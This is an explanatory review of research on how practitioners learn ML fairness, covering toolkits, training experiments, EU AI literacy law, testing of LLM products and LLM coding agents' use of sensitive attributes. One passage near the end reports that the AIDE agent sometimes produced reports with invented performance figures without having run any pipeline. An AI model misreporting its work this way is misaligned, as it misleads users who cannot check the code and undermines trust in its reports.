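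Early users of fairness toolkits had trouble understanding the measures and methods available. In *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee and Singh (2021) compared six toolkits with the needs practitioners described in a focus group, an interview and an anonymous survey. They found that the toolkits were hard to combine with other software and had inadequate documentation and support. Richardson and colleagues, who also published interviews with practitioners in 2021, are among those the review credits with finding confusion about the measures. Deng and colleagues say that people in several studies found the toolkits of the time hard to learn, often because the toolkits did not explain their measures and methods well enough. Some of the ignorance in these studies was therefore due to poor documentation.

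Balayn and colleagues studied whether fairness toolkits change how people work. On the first task, the ten newcomers did not think about fairness on their own. After the tutorial, they discussed unfair outputs, trade-offs between measures and ways to correct the model. "It's not only about the dataset, but there's bias everywhere," said one. Another thought a quick check might reveal something they had not considered. People who already knew a toolkit used it mainly to save time, and one found it a good way to discuss fairness with business staff who could not write code.

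The improvement is real, but it is hard to say what caused it because no comparison group of newcomers did both tasks without a tutorial. Anyone who has just had a lesson on fairness will probably mention fairness in the next exercise. The interviewers also asked about harms along the way, and several newcomers said this discussion had helped them more than the toolkit. One said they would not have considered some of the harms without the questions.

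The same tutorial also left most of the newcomers trusting the toolkit's results too much. The paper gives the number who ran every measure uncritically as six of the ten in one passage and 70% in another. One participant reasoned that if the toolkit implemented the techniques correctly, there was no reason to doubt it. But a correctly implemented measure can still be the wrong one for the task, as when a lender uses demographic parity but should be looking at true positive rates.

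Participants with fairness experience were warier of toolkits. Eleven of the 20 voiced concerns, mainly that toolkits narrow people's thinking and encourage a belief in technical solutions. One participant expected engineers to misuse measures such as the difference in selection rates, because "a lot of people don't even know their definitions".

How people had learned about fairness seemed to matter more than which toolkit they used. The researchers saw no notable difference between users of Fairlearn and users of AI Fairness 360. All ten participants who had discussed fairness extensively with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines chose measures to suit the case. Of those who had learned mainly from the code, half looked at every measure without thinking about its meaning. People who seek out such discussions may be more thoughtful to begin with, so this comparison probably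 exaggerates the benefit of talking, but it fits with what the newcomers said about their interviews.

Toolkits made no visible difference to how participants thought about harms other than unfair outputs, such as intrusive data collection or a system that nobody should have built. Balayn and colleagues also note that in earlier interview studies, people often changed the definition of their modelling task inappropriately to fit an existing tool. For example, a lender that wants to set a fair interest rate might turn the problem into a yes-or-no decision because the toolkit handles those best, and its fairness measure would then not apply to the rates it sets.

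Fairness toolkits are good at showing people that unfairness exists and that they can measure it, but much worse at showing them which measurement to believe. The same person can therefore learn from a toolkit and be misled by it.

### How toolkit use has grown

Most of these studies now describe an earlier period. Before 2022, according to the review, few practitioners knew the toolkits, and many first heard of one when a researcher asked them to try it. Since 2023, researchers have found practitioners using toolkits in their daily work, often to audit products, and adapting them to their own systems. Fairness testing has become habitual for some developers, especially where their employers support them in learning to use the tools. Practitioners also praise toolkits for sparing them the work of writing everything from scratch. (Five of the nine reviewers work for Microsoft, which created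 Fairlearn, but their account of how people use toolkits is hardly an advertisement.)

Mim and colleagues are less optimistic. They write that adoption remains limited and that many practitioners do not know the tools exist. They found 62 free fairness tools on the code-sharing website GitHub, but only 32% were active, meaning that somebody had changed the code within the past year. Old code can still calculate a true positive rate correctly, but it may stop working with newer versions of other software, so an engineer who picks a tool from a search page could waste a day on it. Both accounts may be accurate if a few well-maintained toolkits have spread through large companies while the rest are abandoned.

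Fairness tools are now more widely used, but the review cites recent work in which limited understanding still led people to misapply them or misread their results. In Cinca's study, one of the latest, the researchers deliberately chose people with little experience of bias. The study therefore shows that beginners in 2025 had much the same difficulties as beginners in 2021, but not whether people who have used a toolkit every week for three years still have them.

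Toolkits also remain poorly suited to much of the work. In more than 100 of the 161 papers in the review, researchers found that tools, guidelines and policies for responsible AI were too abstract to apply to real projects. For instance, finance has its own legal definitions of discrimination, and recommender systems can be unfair in how much exposure they give to different sellers or artists. Adapting a general-purpose measure to either field takes knowledge that the engineers who most need a toolkit's help are least likely to have.

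### Guidance inside the tools

Researchers have suggested many ways to build the missing knowledge into the software. Deng and colleagues collect proposals for tools that explain what each measure captures, what it assumes, when it is appropriate and what to do about a bad result. Balayn and colleagues suggest pop-up warnings, questions that check whether the user is paying attention, and a short training session before first use, with different versions for beginners and experts.

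There is much less evidence that any of this works. Fairlearn already contains warnings, but Balayn and colleagues observed that practitioners did not always seem to take notice of them. Direct questions had more effect. When interviewers asked about particular uses of a model and what different choices would mean there, participants started to think about which measures and corrections were suitable. But an interviewer's question is harder to ignore than a message on a screen, and the researchers did not test whether the same questions would work as part of the software, or whether participants would have built fairer models as a result.

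Checklists face a similar difficulty. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, notes that they are often written for general use and can lack the detail a particular team needs to apply them. The data scientists and product managers in the study rewrote items on a fairness checklist and fitted them into their existing tools and routines, whereas practitioners in earlier studies had rarely made checklists part of their daily work. This shows that people will use guidance they can adapt, but not that the adapted version leads to better choices. Teams may be especially likely to delete questions they don't understand.

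Cinca and colleagues propose tools that draw attention to the assumptions behind a measure, which would address the confusion directly. They also suggest combining bias and accuracy into a single score with a *harmonic mean*, an average that stays low if either part is low. The F1-score is also a harmonic mean, so data scientists would find the method familiar.

The single score is less promising, because somebody still has to decide which measure of bias goes into it. The lender's original model had an accuracy of 88%. Its selection rates were 60% and 30%, a ratio of 0.5, and the harmonic mean of 0.88 and 0.5 is 0.64. Its true positive rates were 90% and 80%, a ratio of 0.89, and the harmonic mean of 0.88 and 0.89 is 0.88. The same model would score 0.64 or 0.88 depending on a choice that the user might never see.

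## Training, reminders and learning on the job

If engineers build unfair models because nobody has taught them about bias, teaching them should make their models fairer. Studies of training seldom test this, because it means examining what people build afterwards. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Biased Programmers?* by giving about 400 machine-learning engineers the same task, choosing at random who would get help with bias, and measuring the errors of every model.

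### An experiment with 400 engineers

The engineers had to predict people's mathematics test scores from the kind of biographical facts that appear on a job application. They trained their models on part of an international survey of adult skills, whose participants had taken a standardised test, and then made predictions for 20,000 other people. The researchers had these people's real scores, so they could measure the size and direction of each error. They also included candidates who were identical except for their sex, to find out whether a model would predict lower scores for women.

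Each engineer worked under one of four conditions:

- skewed training data and no help
- representative training data and no help
- the skewed data and a short, non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased
- the skewed data, the same reminder, and a plain-language guide to correcting such data

Cowgill and Dell'Acqua's (2019) registered plan for the experiment, also called *Biased Programmers?*, describes the skewed data as a "dataset of convenience". It consisted of people who fitted the stereotype about who is good at mathematics. For example, suppose that 50 out of 100 women would do well in the test, but the sample includes only 10 of them and 40 of the 50 who would do badly. A model trained on this sample will estimate that a woman has a 20% chance of doing well.

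A standard correction gives more weight to records that were less likely to get into the sample. The women who do well had a one-in-five chance of being included, so each of their records counts five times. The women who do badly had a four-in-five chance, so each of theirs counts 1.25 times. The weighted totals are 10 × 5 = 50 and 40 × 1.25 = 50, which matches the population. The arithmetic is easy, but an engineer will do it only if she suspects that the sample is skewed and can estimate by how much. The reminder could prompt her to suspect a skewed sample, and the guide explained how to correct for it.

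About 80% of the engineers were taking a machine-learning bootcamp at a large university and did the task as graded homework. The others were freelancers whom the researchers hired online. (The researchers give the number of freelancers as 60 and their share as 20%, which would make the total 300. But 8.2 million predictions, at 20,000 per engineer, imply about 410 engineers.)

### What the reminder and the guide changed

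Most of the bias came from the data. Engineers who had representative data built less biased models, and Cowgill and colleagues, in a four-page summary, attribute a third of that benefit to the engineers' own behaviour. With better data, the engineers worked longer and responded more strongly to larger rewards. The researchers explain that an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good. Some of the bias that seems to come from lazy engineers may therefore start with the data too.

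The reminder made models more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance rather than bias. The difference matters because a team could easily mistake one improvement for the other. In general,

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

Suppose a model's predictions for women are 10 points too low on average, and the individual errors scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 30 points. The average squared error is 10² + 30² = 1,000. If a more careful engineer reduces the scatter to 20 points, the average squared error halves to 10² + 20² = 500, but the model still underrates women by 10 points on average. The reminder apparently led people to build better models in general without correcting the skew.

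Engineers who understood the guide did reduce bias. Most did not follow its advice, however, and their models were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had warned in their plan that programmers might not understand the new techniques, might ignore them or might implement them wrongly.

It is harder to explain why the guide would do harm. An engineer who ignored it should have done as well as one who never received it, since both had the same reminder. Perhaps people lost time on the guide or applied only half of it. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the researchers randomised who received the guide but not who followed it, and those who followed it were probably the stronger engineers. Without them, the rest of that group would look worse than the reminder group even if the guide had no effect. For the same reason, the guide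 looks more helpful than it was for those who understood it.

Following instructions on fairness methods does not always make models fairer either. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (2026), an AI coding agent with detailed instructions applied corrections every time, but its models were no fairer.

Teaching people about bias can also lead them to make worse decisions. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) randomly assigned business decision-makers to read different arguments about fairness in AI. Those who read that algorithmic bias is inescapable tended to abandon AI and have people review cases by hand, even when the AI reduced gender and racial disparities. Arguments that compared AI with existing practice had the opposite effect. A course that only teaches people to distrust models could therefore leave decisions to people who are more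 biased than the models.

### Whether the engineer's background mattered

Cowgill and colleagues also tested the belief that engineers from under-represented groups write less biased code, which interviews about team diversity cannot settle. They found no evidence that code was less biased when written by women, members of minorities, or engineers who showed little implicit bias about gender and careers in a psychological test.

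The result is more convincing for women, who made up 29% of the engineers, than for Black and Latino engineers, who made up about 5%. That is roughly 20 people, or five in each of the four groups, so a real difference could easily go unnoticed.

The researchers did find that engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, especially engineers of the same sex, so averaging the predictions of a man's model and a woman's model improves accuracy more than averaging those of two men. Suppose again that each model underrates women by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 30. If two models make identical errors, averaging them leaves the average squared error at 1,000. If their errors vary independently around that average, averaging halves the variance from 900 to 450, and the average squared error falls to 550. But the average prediction for women is still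 10 points too low, because averaging cannot remove an error that both models share.

This advantage of mixed teams is real but narrow, because most teams build one model together instead of averaging one from each member. It is also easy to misreport. The experiment does not support VentureBeat's headline, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, although the article does describe the correlated errors.

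### How closely the experiment resembles industry work

The bootcamp participants had an average of 1.2 years' work experience, and half had eight months or less, although 31% had already worked as software engineers at a household-name company. The freelancers averaged almost four years. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had planned to recruit 200 freelancers but got far fewer, so the results mostly describe people at the start of their careers. More experienced engineers might have made better use of the guide.

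In other ways the task was easier than real work. The labels were correct test scores, and the only planned flaw was in how people were selected, which reweighting can fix. Nobody had to decide what to predict, which groups to compare or which fairness measure to use. The guide would not have helped the team that built the hospital model, because their problem was the label rather than the sample.

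The engineers also had an incentive to correct the skew, because they earned grades or prizes for accurate predictions on a representative set of people. An employer that tests models on the same skewed data it used for training will penalise the correction, because the corrected model will fit those data less well. If most engineers did not follow a short guide when it could have raised their grade, probably even fewer will follow one at work without that reward.

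But the engineers worked alone on a homework problem, with nobody to explain the difficult parts. A colleague who had used the method before could have helped them, and colleagues are one of the main sources from which practitioners learn about fairness.

### How practitioners learn at work

The engineers in the guide group were given a document that addressed their exact problem, but at work people usually have to find such guidance themselves. For *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* (2024), Madaio, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners at four technology companies and 24 people who had created responsible AI training for practitioners. The practitioners all had some experience with responsible AI, so they had probably learned more about it than their colleagues.

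Few practitioners had learned about ethics in computer science courses. Madaio and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 200 university courses on AI and machine learning, in which only 12% of the syllabuses mentioned any ethical topic. Those courses usually covered it only in the last few weeks. Some employers required training, but many practitioners taught themselves from online courses, research papers, books on algorithmic bias and social media.

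People who teach themselves have to know what to look for. One educator pointed out that a newcomer searching for the company's training might not know that the company had switched from the term "fairness" to "responsible AI". Similarly, an engineer who has never heard of proxies will not search for a way to detect them. Many also worried about whether they could trust what they found. A product manager who had learned largely by following people on Twitter wanted "an authorized dealer of information". Posts spread there because people find them striking, so a careful explanation of precision is unlikely to spread.

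Practitioners also learned from each other through team chats, reading groups and casual conversation. Several were teaching their colleagues while still learning themselves. In *The Conduit by which Change Happens*, Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio (2025) held workshops with 21 educators in industry and found that this kind of learning continues through the main phases of responsible AI work. Unlike a guide, a colleague can notice that someone has misunderstood and explain the point again using the team's own product. Balayn and colleagues also found that people who had discussed fairness at length chose their measures more carefully.

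What people learn from colleagues depends on who those colleagues are. One educator said that software engineers improve by learning from people who have been there for decades, but that responsible AI involves values, and people's values differ. A junior engineer may learn a senior engineer's prejudices. Another educator mentioned team leads who shut everyone down. This kind of learning is also fragile, because often nobody is responsible for teaching. Companies had moved some of the educators' teams elsewhere or laid people off, and one person described creating training as "not my job anymore".

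### What courses teach

The courses that Madaio and colleagues heard about mostly taught people to calculate fairness measures for different groups, use toolkits such as Fairlearn and follow their company's review process. For generative models, they also taught *adversarial testing*, in which people try to provoke harmful outputs. Educators chose technical material partly because engineers are comfortable with it and partly because it can be marked. An instructor can check whether a student has calculated the true positive rate for each group correctly, but has no answer key for whether the student has thought of the right groups.

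A course like this would help the lender's data scientist who only compared two accuracy figures, but would do little for the one who compared men with women and missed the farm workers. One educator said that choosing which groups to compare means asking who holds privilege in a particular community, and that such questions are hard to teach.

Another educator had students reproduce a research paper on removing gender bias from *word embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language system. The educator worried that students would leave thinking "we can solve gender bias by just doing some linear algebra", but suspected that without the exercise they would not care about the subject at all. That seems a good reason to keep the exercise and follow it with a case that linear algebra cannot solve, such as the hospital's choice of cost.

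Practitioners wanted training built around real examples of harm, and some educators already taught with case studies. *Using Case Studies to Teach Responsible AI to Industry Practitioners* describes workshops that researchers developed and ran with Meta, in which participants worked through interactive case studies. Many of the people Madaio and colleagues interviewed also wanted to learn how to raise a concern with a manager, a skill that educators struggled to teach. One practitioner felt unprepared even to start a conversation with colleagues about responsible AI.

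Such teaching works best in small groups with an instructor, but employers wanted courses that large numbers of people could finish quickly. One educator designed an exercise to take 45 minutes to an hour, and another suggested a five-minute video. Courses this short can convey that fairness matters or show why deleting a column is not enough, but they leave no time to argue about which error is worse.

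The learners often wanted to know exactly what the company's review process required so that they could do it. Educators feared that this would encourage box-ticking. They may be right, but it is reasonable for an engineer with a deadline to want clear instructions, and critical thinking is a poor substitute for knowing which groups to test. The harder problem is that most people in the Columbia experiment didn't follow the guide, even though it was practical and specific.

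### Getting people to think about harm

Some people who take a course do not believe it applies to them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on about 22 hours of meetings observed in 2023 at a technology organisation. The organisation already had templates, workflows and training modules for responsible AI, but its data scientists largely ignored them. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation when filling in a design template. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if she had to, and another team completed them afterwards to satisfy clients. The study covered only one organisation, and the researchers could not record the meetings.

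The researchers then tried to interest such people with stories. They advertised for participants without emphasising responsible AI, filtered out applicants who were already keen on it, and analysed the work of 29 practitioners. Each participant filled in two parts of a fairness assessment for one of their own projects, the first unaided. For the second, a language model supplied two stories about harm that the project might cause. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to receive either ordinary stories or more vivid ones.

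In one of the vivid stories, a company uses AI to schedule lift maintenance. The model learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and postpones its repairs, until the lift breaks down and traps the disabled employee who depends on it. The story's useful lesson about data is that usage is a bad measure of how much somebody needs a lift.

People who read vivid stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary ones, and named five times as many new categories of harm. The researchers assigned the stories at random, so the stories probably caused much of the difference, though each group had only about 15 people. The ratios may also be this large because the people who read ordinary stories added very little.

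Longer lists of harms are encouraging, especially from people who had shown little interest, but some of the harms may be far-fetched. When the researchers had a language model rate a larger set of stories, it marked 89% of the vivid ones as relevant, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones. The researchers also noticed that some were overly dramatic. A team looking for the next scandal could miss a source of harm as mundane as the insurance-cost column in the hospital model.

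Companies have tried games and quizzes for the same purpose. An educator in Madaio's study had a colleague who created games to teach staff the company's principles on responsible AI, and who found that employees knew the principles existed but could not name or explain any of them. This was a crude test, but it revealed more than asking employees whether they had heard of the principles. Nahar and colleagues cite research on games in which interest rose at first and then fell as the novelty wore off.

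### Satisfied learners and changed systems

Most evaluations do not even count the harms people name. Educators told Madaio and colleagues that they relied on anecdotal course evaluations and testimonials from learners, which can show that a course was clear or enjoyable but not that anyone who took it later found, or could have found, an unfair model.

Research on tools for responsible AI has the same weakness. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications that evaluated 27 tools, including checklists, workshop guides and software. It distinguishes *usability*, how easily people can use a tool, from *effectiveness*, whether using the tool causes the intended change. For example, a form that documents datasets is usable if engineers can fill it in, and it might be considered effective if fewer people then misuse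 the data.

Most of the evaluations were small, qualitative laboratory studies of usability. These are a sensible place to start, because a tool has to be usable to help anyone, and they are much cheaper than following teams for a year to see what they build. But they leave companies to choose between courses and tools without knowing whether any of them work. Berman and colleagues suggest learning from education research, where the US government set up a clearing house to judge the evidence on new curricula and teaching methods. Schools vary at least as much as software companies do, so variety among companies is a weak reason not to attempt similar evaluations.

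The studies of training measure different things. The testimonials record satisfaction. Nahar and colleagues measured behaviour during a session of about an hour, and their follow-up two months later relied on participants' own accounts of what they had changed. Only Cowgill and colleagues measured the models, which were homework or competition entries that no employer used to select anyone. Teaching looked less effective the closer a study came to measuring fairness in a finished model. With so few studies, that may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to be wary of courses whose only evidence is that people liked them.

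### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to help their staff understand AI. Article 4 applies to *providers*, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and to *deployers*, which use them. It originally required both to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, weakened this duty. Companies must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the old and new wording together.

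The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that strict obligations did not suit every kind of company and created extra work, particularly for smaller ones. The change makes the duty easier to meet and harder to enforce. Before it, a regulator could have asked whether an engineer knew enough, but now it can ask little more than whether the company made an effort suited to its staff and systems.

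Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, tells companies in its guide *AI literacy* that they do not need standardised courses, certificates or a special AI officer. It advises them to keep records of what they do, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone is harmed. Before the amendment, the European Commission warned in its *AI literacy questions and answers* that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. A company that did only this would still struggle to show that it had considered its employees' experience and training, as Article 4 continues to require.

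Article 4 does not mention bias or fairness, but it covers them indirectly because the Act's definition of AI literacy includes awareness of the harm that AI can cause, and discrimination is such a harm. Companies must also consider the people on whom they will use a system. A lender that took these requirements seriously would teach its staff how a model can be unfair to reliable borrowers in group B. But a general course on the risks of chatbots might well satisfy the article, which does not require anyone to learn what a true positive rate is.

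It is also unclear how well the article covers the people who build models. It refers to staff and others "dealing with the operation and use of AI systems", which describes a loan officer who uses a lender's model better than the engineer who trained it. But the Bundesnetzagentur advises companies to consider who develops their systems as well as who uses them.

Other parts of the Act deal with bias directly. Providers of high-risk systems must detect, prevent and correct bias that could lead to illegal discrimination. The new Article 4a allows them to process specially protected personal data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary for that purpose. It gives other providers and deployers the same permission but does not require them to look for bias. The duty on high-risk providers may improve engineers' knowledge more than the article on literacy does, because a company that has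 to find and correct bias will need somebody who knows how.

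## How generative AI changes what teams need to know

Courses and toolkits mostly cover how to check models that give each person a score or a yes-or-no decision. Many teams now build products on *large language models* (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, and LLM outputs are seldom that simple. Engineers also leave more of the machine-learning code to AI agents, so the agents choose the features and corrections that a data scientist used to choose.

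### Why the loan measures do not carry over

Suppose the lender adds a chatbot to answer customers' questions about borrowing. A man and a woman with the same income each ask whether to apply for a loan. The chatbot tells him about the cheapest option and advises her to build up savings first. This looks unfair, but the lender cannot calculate a true positive rate, because the chatbot has not approved or refused anybody and no repayment record will show which answer was right. As the survey *Fairness in Large Language Models* (2024) explains, measures such as demographic parity need a label for each case and a count of each group's members under each label, and generated text comes with neither.

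The team can still measure a single behaviour, such as how often the chatbot mentions the cheapest loan. It could write questions that differ only in the customer's name and ask each one many times, since an LLM may answer the same question differently each time. If the chatbot mentions the cheapest loan in 60 of 100 answers to men and 48 of 100 answers to women, the gap is 12 points, but the margin of error is about 14 points. With 1,000 answers for each sex, the margin falls to about 4 points. These statistics are routine, but deciding what to count is harder, because a chatbot could mention the cheapest loan equally often to everyone and still talk down to women.

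*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that no general-purpose LLM can be fair by the usual measures. A lender may want to keep gender out of its decisions, but someone using the same model to write an email about a workplace dispute may need to mention it. Each use affects a different population and makes different attributes sensitive. Deleting sensitive attributes from tables already fails because other columns act as proxies for them, and deleting them from text is not even possible. One example in the paper is a sentence saying that Alice's trip to South America was easy because she grew up in Portugal. Without Portugal, the sentence no longer explains why her trip was easy.

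The argument is strongest against companies that sell one model for every purpose. A team with a single product has far fewer uses to consider, and if it uses an LLM to shortlist job applicants, the selection rate and the other measures used for loans apply again. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend testing models in specific contexts. To test a chatbot this way, the lender's team needs to know which stereotypes its customers face and which answers they would find condescending.

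### How practitioners test generative products

Researchers have published many datasets and benchmarks for measuring stereotypes and other representational harms. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 practitioners who had to measure such harms in LLM systems. No more than two of the 12 used any one of these datasets or benchmarks, and all 12 had rejected some as too general for their product. One wanted to measure gender bias in systems that detect hate speech, but found that many examples in the relevant dataset merely contained words about gender. Half were uncomfortable using any public benchmark, because a model's developers may have trained it on the answers.

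Most of the 12 participants wrote their own tests. Writing a test requires knowing who might be harmed and how, and two participants said that measuring these harms required cultural context or expertise in social science. The results were also hard to interpret. One participant said that after running a test "you end up with a number" and then have to decide when that number becomes a problem.

The interviewees were mostly research scientists and engineers whose job was to evaluate LLM systems, so inexperience alone does not explain their difficulties. Some lacked time to look for existing tests or could not use them for legal or security reasons. Several put off measuring harms that they had no clear way to fix. The interviews took place in mid-2024. The researchers emailed 73 strangers and got one interview, and the sample may lean towards people with complaints.

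Other teams test more casually. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, including four designers and two marketing professionals. Most of the 19 built products on other companies' models. Their methods ranged from formal procedures to "vibe checks", which meant reading some outputs and judging whether they seemed right. The study covers evaluation in general, not only fairness. The researchers defend vibe checks as a necessary response to unpredictable outputs, and a designer may notice a condescending tone that no benchmark would catch.

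For fairness, though, a vibe check has two serious weaknesses. It depends on what the reader finds objectionable, so it misses the same problems the team does. It also shows one answer at a time, whereas many disparities appear only when someone compares many answers. A person who read ten of the lender's chatbot conversations would not notice the difference between 60% and 48%.

Policy staff have a different role in this work. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) included four practitioners who evaluated or governed AI at an e-commerce platform. One was in charge of the protocols for *red-teaming* (adversarial testing), another tracked the findings through tickets and quarterly reports, and a third graded the severity of each failure under the company's policy. When work is divided this way, a tester has to know the policy well enough to recognise a failure, and the person who grades it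 has to understand the product. Smaller companies may have nobody in these posts. Most participants in the study by Boufaied and colleagues worked in teams of four to 12 people.

*Position* (2026), which attributes persistent unfairness in generative models mainly to poor evaluation, proposes "Fairness Cards" to accompany published results. A card would list which prompts the testers used, which groups they compared, how they scored the answers and how they handled refusals. These choices can change the result. For example, if a chatbot refuses one group's questions more often and the testers discard refusals, their figures will not show this disparity. A card would help a compliance officer only if she knew to ask how the testers handled refusals.

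### When another company owns the model

The lender may rent its chatbot from a software firm that built it on a third company's model. Each of the three can add a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the customer does not see. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each company can see only its own instructions. If the chatbot treats women worse, the lender cannot tell whether the cause is its own prompt, another company's or a combination.

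The lender could remove its own instructions and repeat the test. If the gap disappeared, those instructions would be at least part of the cause. If the gap remained, the lender could not separate the effect of the software firm's prompt from that of the underlying model without the firm's help. Van der Maden and colleagues found a similar problem inside teams. The teams collected results but could not use them to make improvements, because they did not know whether the prompt, the search for relevant documents or the model was at fault.

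Training the lender's staff would not solve this, because another company holds the information they lack. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that companies that provide such models should disclose their supply-chain relationships, so that outsiders can trace a harm to its source. Staff still need to know enough to ask for this information before they sign a contract.

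### What agents do with sensitive attributes

AI can also write the code for an ordinary prediction model. *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (Bui, Heilmann and colleagues, April 2026) tested ten LLMs, including GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, by asking them to write a *pipeline*, the code that prepares data and trains a model on it. The tasks came from seven datasets on subjects such as credit, insurance and reoffending. Each dataset listed some sensitive attributes, some ordinary ones and three useless ones, such as a person's favourite colour. The LLMs wrote their code in one attempt, unlike an agent, which runs its code and revises it.

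On average, a sensitive attribute appeared as a predictive feature in about 88% of the pipelines. When the same LLMs wrote simple if-then rules instead, the figure was about 59%. (The paper gives slightly different averages in different passages.) The LLMs were selective about which columns they used. Llama 3.3, for example, included 89% of the sensitive attributes but only 11% of the useless ones.

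Bui and colleagues call this a deliberate choice, which seems too strong. They told the LLMs that they could use any of the listed attributes but should use only useful ones. Race and sex can help predict an outcome in a dataset, whereas a favourite colour cannot, so the LLMs arguably followed their instructions.

The study also counts any use of a sensitive attribute as bias, a standard that many fairness researchers reject because a model can discriminate through proxies. A lending model that relied on postcodes would score 0% for bias, the best possible result, and a medical model with a good reason to use sex would count as biased. The researchers acknowledge that a model with a sensitive attribute does not necessarily make biased predictions, and that they did not examine proxies. They also never trained the models, so the fairness of the predictions is unknown.

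Some methods for correcting bias need the sensitive attribute during training, so the researchers read 180 pipelines that included such attributes to see whether this explained their use. Every one used them as ordinary features with no correction. The study therefore shows that these LLMs rarely checked whether using race was justified. In lending, using race as a feature could by itself break the law.

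The wording of the request made a large difference. Telling the LLMs to avoid biased code had almost no effect, and the nine models in this test still used sensitive attributes about 90% of the time on average. Forbidding sensitive attributes without naming them lowered the average to about 67%. When the researchers listed the attributes to avoid, three of the larger models used them only 3% to 9% of the time, but the smaller CodeGemma 7B still used them 76% of the time. An engineer who could write that list would get very different code from one who only asked for fairness.

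*Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Chen, Tang and Storer, June 2026) used a stricter test on code from GPT-4o and Gemini. The researchers changed only a person's sensitive attribute and checked whether the decision changed, so an attribute that appeared in the code without affecting anyone did not count. Bias was still common after four attempts to reduce it. However, the researchers called a program biased only if changing the attribute changed the outcome for more than 10% of people, a threshold they admit has no theoretical basis. A program that changed 900 out of 10,000 decisions would pass, as would one that relied on postcodes instead of the sensitive attribute.

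Another approach is to have one agent check another's work. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes an agent that reads generated code and rewrites any logic that depends on restricted attributes, particularly gender, race and religion. This should help with the problem that Bui and colleagues found, but it builds in the same standard of fairness, so a team that relied on it would still need someone to ask about the postcodes.

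### Two agents and a skin cancer model

In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (June 2026), Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter reported a small experiment that measured the fairness of finished models. They gave two agents a dataset of more than 17,000 skin images labelled by skin tone and asked for a model that could recognise melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. AIDE used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, while Amazon's MLZero used GPT-4.1. The researchers tested the resulting models on 656 images from a separate collection, balanced between light and dark skin.

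They measured quality by *AUC*, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen malignant image than to a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. They measured fairness by the difference in AUC between the skin tones on which a model did best and worst. Both measures are needed, because a model that guessed at random for everybody would have no gap.

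Each agent worked seven times under each of four instructions:

- The first described the task in a dermatologist's words and did not mention fairness.
- The second added "Be fair towards skin tone."
- The third asked for the smallest possible AUC gap without a loss in overall performance.
- The fourth also suggested methods, such as giving some groups more weight in training.

With the first two instructions, AIDE never used the skin-tone column. With the third, three of its seven pipelines measured fairness correctly and included steps meant to improve it, and with the fourth, all seven did. When asked simply for fairness, MLZero reweighted the malignant and harmless classes, which had nothing to do with skin tone. Even with the fourth instruction, only two of its seven pipelines gave weight to skin-tone groups.

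None of this made the models fairer. After AIDE's corrections, the AUC for the darkest skin was often still close to guessing. All the agents' models scored at least ten points below a panel of dermatologists, and they were worse in both quality and fairness than three pipelines written by experts. The fairest expert pipeline used a cleaned version of the images, and its developers chose when to stop training by considering both the overall AUC and the gap. These steps improved the data and the selection of the final model, whereas the agents mostly reweighted images, which adds no information about dark skin.

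The experiment covers one medical task, and its GPT-4.1-era models were already old when the results were published. A fault in AIDE may be more worrying than the scores. The researchers had to fix it because some runs produced reports with invented performance figures without having successfully executed any pipeline. A dermatologist who could not read code would have had little reason to doubt those figures.

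### Better results with a clearer target

*FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) reported much better results. The system examines a dataset, suggests sensitive attributes, a fairness measure and a correction method, and lets the user change any of these. It then adjusts the model until the gap between groups is close to a limit the user has set. The researchers tested it with five LLMs on two well-known datasets, Adult (people's incomes) and Law School (bar exam results). With a limit of 5 percentage points and a tolerance of 1 point, every reported gap in selection or error rates was below 6 points. Accuracy was about 82% to 85% on Adult and usually about 90% on Law School, although it fell to 72.5% in one case.

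| | Bui and colleagues | *Be Fair!* | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | April 2026 | June 2026 | October 2025 |
| LLMs | Ten, including GPT-5 Mini and Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini | Gemini 2.0, o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V2 |
| Data | Seven tables | Skin images | Two tables |
| Fairness goal | None at first, then instructions to avoid bias | From none to a measure and suggested methods | A measure and a numerical limit |
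| What researchers measured | Use of sensitive attributes in code | AUC gap between skin tones | Gaps in selection or error rates |
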